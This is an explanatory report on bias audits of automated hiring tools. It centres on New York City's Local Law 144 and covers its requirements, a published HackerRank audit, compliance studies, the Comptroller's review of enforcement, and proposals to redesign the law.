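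A standard checklist makes audits comparable and cheap enough to repeat. But the auditor then mostly reads what the company has prepared, and the company can learn the checklist and write documents to match. Raji and colleagues cite research in which more rule-based procedures reduced auditors' errors in Belgium, but also a warning that very detailed rules encourage box-ticking. Some direct testing of the algorithm, even a few thousand queries, would make the documents harder to fake.

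Data agreements should let companies correct errors and protect secrets without giving them a veto, as the pymetrics agreement did. Upstart's monitor made the final decision on its own conclusions, but an agreement should also let the auditor publish each group's selection rate, which does not reveal how a model works.

People who audit without permission need legal protection. In the United States, their main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that companies have cited against people who collect data from websites. In 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms of service for research is not a crime under the act. Farley and Lansang report that auditors' fears persisted even after such rulings, which is understandable because a company can still close a researcher's account or complain of a breach of privacy or copyright. A statute could protect auditors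 who follow set rules on privacy and security. Raji and colleagues propose revoking the accreditation of auditors who sell what they learn.

Finally, someone has to receive the findings. Raji and colleagues propose a national register of audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved readers. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which overseers keep certain faults in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This would make companies less afraid to look for problems, provided someone checks the repairs.

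Sending information to an outside body is useful only if that body wants it. Upstart already had to give the CFPB regular tests of its model and research into fairer alternatives under a "no-action letter", an assurance about how a regulator intends to treat a product. When the monitorship ended in 2024, the monitor, Upstart and the two groups jointly asked regulators to explain how lenders should judge such alternatives. The CFPB has since dropped disparate impact from its lending rule.

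### How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

Most of these proposals come from financial auditing, where the history supports the emphasis on independence. Enron, an American energy company, paid the firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Enron's accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the board could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect. Oversight appears to improve audits, and there is no apparent reason that auditors of algorithms would need it less.

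The comparison with financial auditing is weaker in other respects. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that the profession has debated for decades. The nearest equivalent for algorithms is a handful of fairness measures that can conflict with one another. Financial auditors also give one of four standard opinions, which investors understand. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points out that AI auditing has no agreed equivalent, and that New York City's hiring law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. The paper, written by staff of a firm that sells these audits, also admits that little stops an auditor from winning clients by making the audit easy. Financial auditing has the same problem, known as opinion shopping, but its regulators can punish it.

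Audits of algorithms also differ from financial audits in who relies on them and what they check. Investors can read a financial auditor's opinion before they buy, and sell if they dislike it. A job applicant can't choose a different screening algorithm, so publishing a bad result puts little direct pressure on the employer. A financial auditor also checks a statement that the law already requires the company to make. Few laws require a company to state its selection rates or which fairer models it rejected, so an auditor of algorithms often has no statement to check. Requiring disparate impact assessments would make companies write one, which is why assessments and audits work better together than either does alone.

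## New York City's audit law in practice

New York City was the first place in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), so its law is the best available test of compulsory external audits. The City Council passed the law, which requires outside audits of hiring software, in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) rewrote the detailed rules twice and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

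### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, label or recommendation, if a computer determined at least some of the inputs or their weights.

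The audit requirement also applies only if the employer relies heavily on the tool. Under the DCWP's rules, this means using the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule a human's conclusion. For example, an employer that gives a résumé screener's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, but an employer that gives the same screener's score 30% and the other criteria 35% each does not.

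Software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply is not covered either, because the law protects only people who have applied for a particular job and employees being considered for promotion. The fixed age limits that iTutorGroup's software allegedly enforced would probably not be covered, since a computer didn't choose them. Even if they were, the audit would not test for age bias, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

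For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and adverse impact ratio (which the city's rules call an impact ratio) by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This simple method ignores the employer's pass mark. Take the earlier hiring test, on which white applicants average 60 and Black applicants 55, with a standard deviation of 10. If equal numbers of each apply, the median is 57.5, and about 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants score above it. The audited ratio would be 0.67 for every employer using the test, but the actual ratio would be 0.87 with a pass mark of 47 and 0.37 with a pass mark of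 73.

The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay the fee. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that auditors need no approval from the city. As Cen and Alur note, the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

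The employer must post the audit's date, the source of the data, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. For each group, it must post the number of people, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. It must also tell job and promotion candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days beforehand. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

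The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

The law does not define an acceptable audit result. The rules include an example audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.78 for Black applicants. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool. The DCWP tells employers that other discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce those laws.

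### One published audit

HackerRank sells employers coding tests and software that flags candidates who may have cheated. HackerRank (2024) posted an audit summary for this software that includes a July 2024 opinion from BABL AI, the firm whose staff proposed the "criterion audit". HackerRank ran the audit's tests itself in May 2023, on data from November 2022 to February 2023. BABL AI inspected the documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff, watched some of the calculations and passed the system.

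The audit counted a candidate as selected if the software did not flag them:

| Group | Candidates | Not flagged | Impact ratio as posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,127 | 86.0% | 1.000 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 0.971 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 0.900 |
| Black | 1,070 | 76.2% | 0.866 |

All the ratios, including 0.982 for women relative to men, pass the four-fifths rule easily. Counting flags instead shows a larger disparity, with the software flagging 23.8% of Black candidates, 1.7 times the 14.0% rate for Hispanic candidates. The gap has a z of about 5.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. HackerRank says the software never rejects anyone automatically and that customers review the flagged tests. The audit didn't measure what customers did with those tests.

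HackerRank had no record of candidates' race or sex and inferred both from their names. Under the DCWP's guidance, auditors can't use inferred data. BABL AI disclosed the problem and reasoned that the data would probably count as "test data", which the rules permit when an employer's real records are insufficient. The city has set no standards for test data.

The posted tables also contain mistakes. They give 76.2 divided by 86.0 as 0.866 instead of 0.886. In the table that combines race and sex, the labels for the white and Asian rows seem to be swapped, and the row for Black women repeats the one for Black men, including the count of 807 candidates. These errors may have arisen when the audit was copied to the web page, but that is the version the public reads. BABL AI also declined to say whether the law covers the cheating detector.

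### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers to find out how many complied with the law. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and the researchers checked their findings.

The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

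The 95% of employers for whom no audit was found were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool isn't covered. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it. It may have posted the documents somewhere obscure, or sent its notice by email, which the law allows. Some of these explanations involve violations and others are lawful, but outsiders can't tell which applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

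They also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping avoids the audit, but it doesn't show whether the employer's human recruiters are fairer.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But employers have a strong incentive to publish favorable audits and withhold the others. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 tools pass the rule and 40 fail it, and that half of the employers with passing tools publish their audits but only a tenth of those with failing tools do. The public would see 30 passes and four failures, a failure rate of 12% when the real one is 40%.

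There is some evidence that this happens. One employer's report had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the employer took it down before the students began searching, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Auditors have provided better evidence.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Some interviewees thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. If they are right, nine failures in 386 ratios is an implausibly low count. But auditors see only the companies that hire them, so these accounts can't show how common either problem is.

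A company's lawyer could well advise against publishing a bad audit. Publishing it gives plaintiffs the kind of selection rates that Mobley had to sue to get, while withholding it risks a fine that starts at $500 or less. Wright and colleagues think employers may reasonably see the city's penalties as the smaller risk.

The auditors also had trouble getting data. Most employers rent their tools, so the vendor holds the model and often the records, while the legal duty falls on the employer. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data requirements and data reliability among the law's main problems. Their firm, Eticas.ai, built software to automate the audits.

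Auditors were also concerned about the law's scope, and worried that its loose wording would let unscrupulous companies pick convenient data or comply in form only. Groves and colleagues attributed the definition of a covered tool partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing its rules. They thought the same lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audit.

### What the published audits leave out

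Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit each year for any tool still in use.

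In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which looks much worse than the 2023 result. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 37% of audits would include at least one such ratio. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

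Missing data matter more than the reported ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool either rejected or selected them all.

HackerRank's audit can illustrate the method. The software left about 815 of 1,070 Black candidates unflagged, and another 1,053 candidates had no recorded race. If those 1,053 were all Black, the impact ratio would fall to 0.45 if the software flagged all of them and would be 1.02 if it flagged none. That range is unrealistically wide, since the candidates with no recorded race surely weren't all of one race. A milder assumption is that they had the same racial mix as everyone else, so that about 217 were Black. If the software flagged all 217, the ratio would be about 0.74, still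 below four-fifths.

Across all the audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These percentages don't estimate how many ratios are actually below 0.8, but they do mean that many of the published passes are uncertain. The law requires employers to report how many people they left out, but not to disclose this uncertainty.

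An employer can rely on an audit that pools its records with other employers', for any type of job, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Combining jobs can hide a large gap in one of them, as the pymetrics study found. Sarah Bana, one of that study's researchers, told HR Dive that buyers tend to take the claim that a product has been audited "at face value".

In New York, it is hard to tell when an audit uses pooled data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the video interview company HireVue with many identical numbers, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the data came from each employer's own hiring. In 62% of the audits they studied, they couldn't identify the job.

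Test data appeared in only 16% of the reports but were sometimes worse. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another audit's test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Audits like these give no information about a tool's effect on applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how the DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They have some stake in the subject because they work for DCI Consulting, which conducts the audits the law requires for employers and produced the HireVue reports with the identical numbers.

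The DCWP checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office.

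Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations. But the agency took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published an audit, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. These were the easiest companies to check and probably among the most law-abiding, so the review provides little evidence about employers that had not published one.

The DCWP had received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The agency's records often omitted what a complaint was about and how it ended.

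Complaints are scarce partly because the DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Applicants usually learn that an employer uses one from the legally required notice, so they are unlikely to know about the tool if the employer fails to send it.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It seems to have had little basis for judging compliance, since it had received few complaints and done little checking of its own. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations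 that the Comptroller had found.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the agency's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Most of the new initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service.

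The Comptroller found that enforcement under Local Law 144 had been rare and poorly documented, and no fine under it is publicly known. The Council has not strengthened the law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's page for employers and applicants, lists only the original law, the rules and the guidance.

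### What a different design would cure

The law's narrow definition of covered tools is its easiest fault to fix. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Two employers with the same résumé screener would then both need an audit. The city could partly broaden the definition without a new statute, because the test of whether a score outweighs every other criterion comes from the DCWP's rules. The Council's text covers any tool that "substantially" assists a decision. But under a broader definition, employers would lose a reason to rely less on the score.

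A broader definition would not end employers' discretion, because outsiders still couldn't distinguish an employer with no tool from one hiding its audit. The city could address this by requiring every employer above a certain size to report each year which screening tools it uses, or declare that it uses none. An inspector could check the declarations against vendors' customer lists. Wright and Gerchick and their colleagues want a public repository of audits, which would also stop employers from overwriting last year's report with this year's. Without the declarations, though, the repository would contain only what employers chose to disclose.

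The DCWP could address the problem of pooled data by changing its rules, without a change to the law. It could require audits to report each employer's own rates for each job and allow pooling only where there were too few applicants. Many jobs would have too few, because an auditor needs a few hundred applicants from each group to tell a moderate gap from chance. Splitting the data would also make missing answers about race a bigger problem, so the city would have to get more applicants to answer. It could also let auditors use estimates of race openly and report the estimates' errors, instead of banning estimates and leaving auditors to call them test data.

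No change to the audit would make an employer fix a disparity. The audit covers only the first step of the three-step disparate impact test, so the employer never has to justify a gap or look for a fairer tool. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A duty to explain any large gap and list the alternatives considered would fit existing discrimination law better, and would in effect add a disparate impact assessment to the audit. Either requirement would make employers more reluctant to publish a bad audit, so the city should introduce it only after the declarations. Before then, it would mainly persuade more employers to publish nothing.

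The DCWP relies on complaints mostly by choice. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. It could therefore inspect a sample of employers each year without waiting for the Council to change the law. Levine has the staff to try this and could sensibly start with the 17 potential violations that the agency declined to investigate in full.
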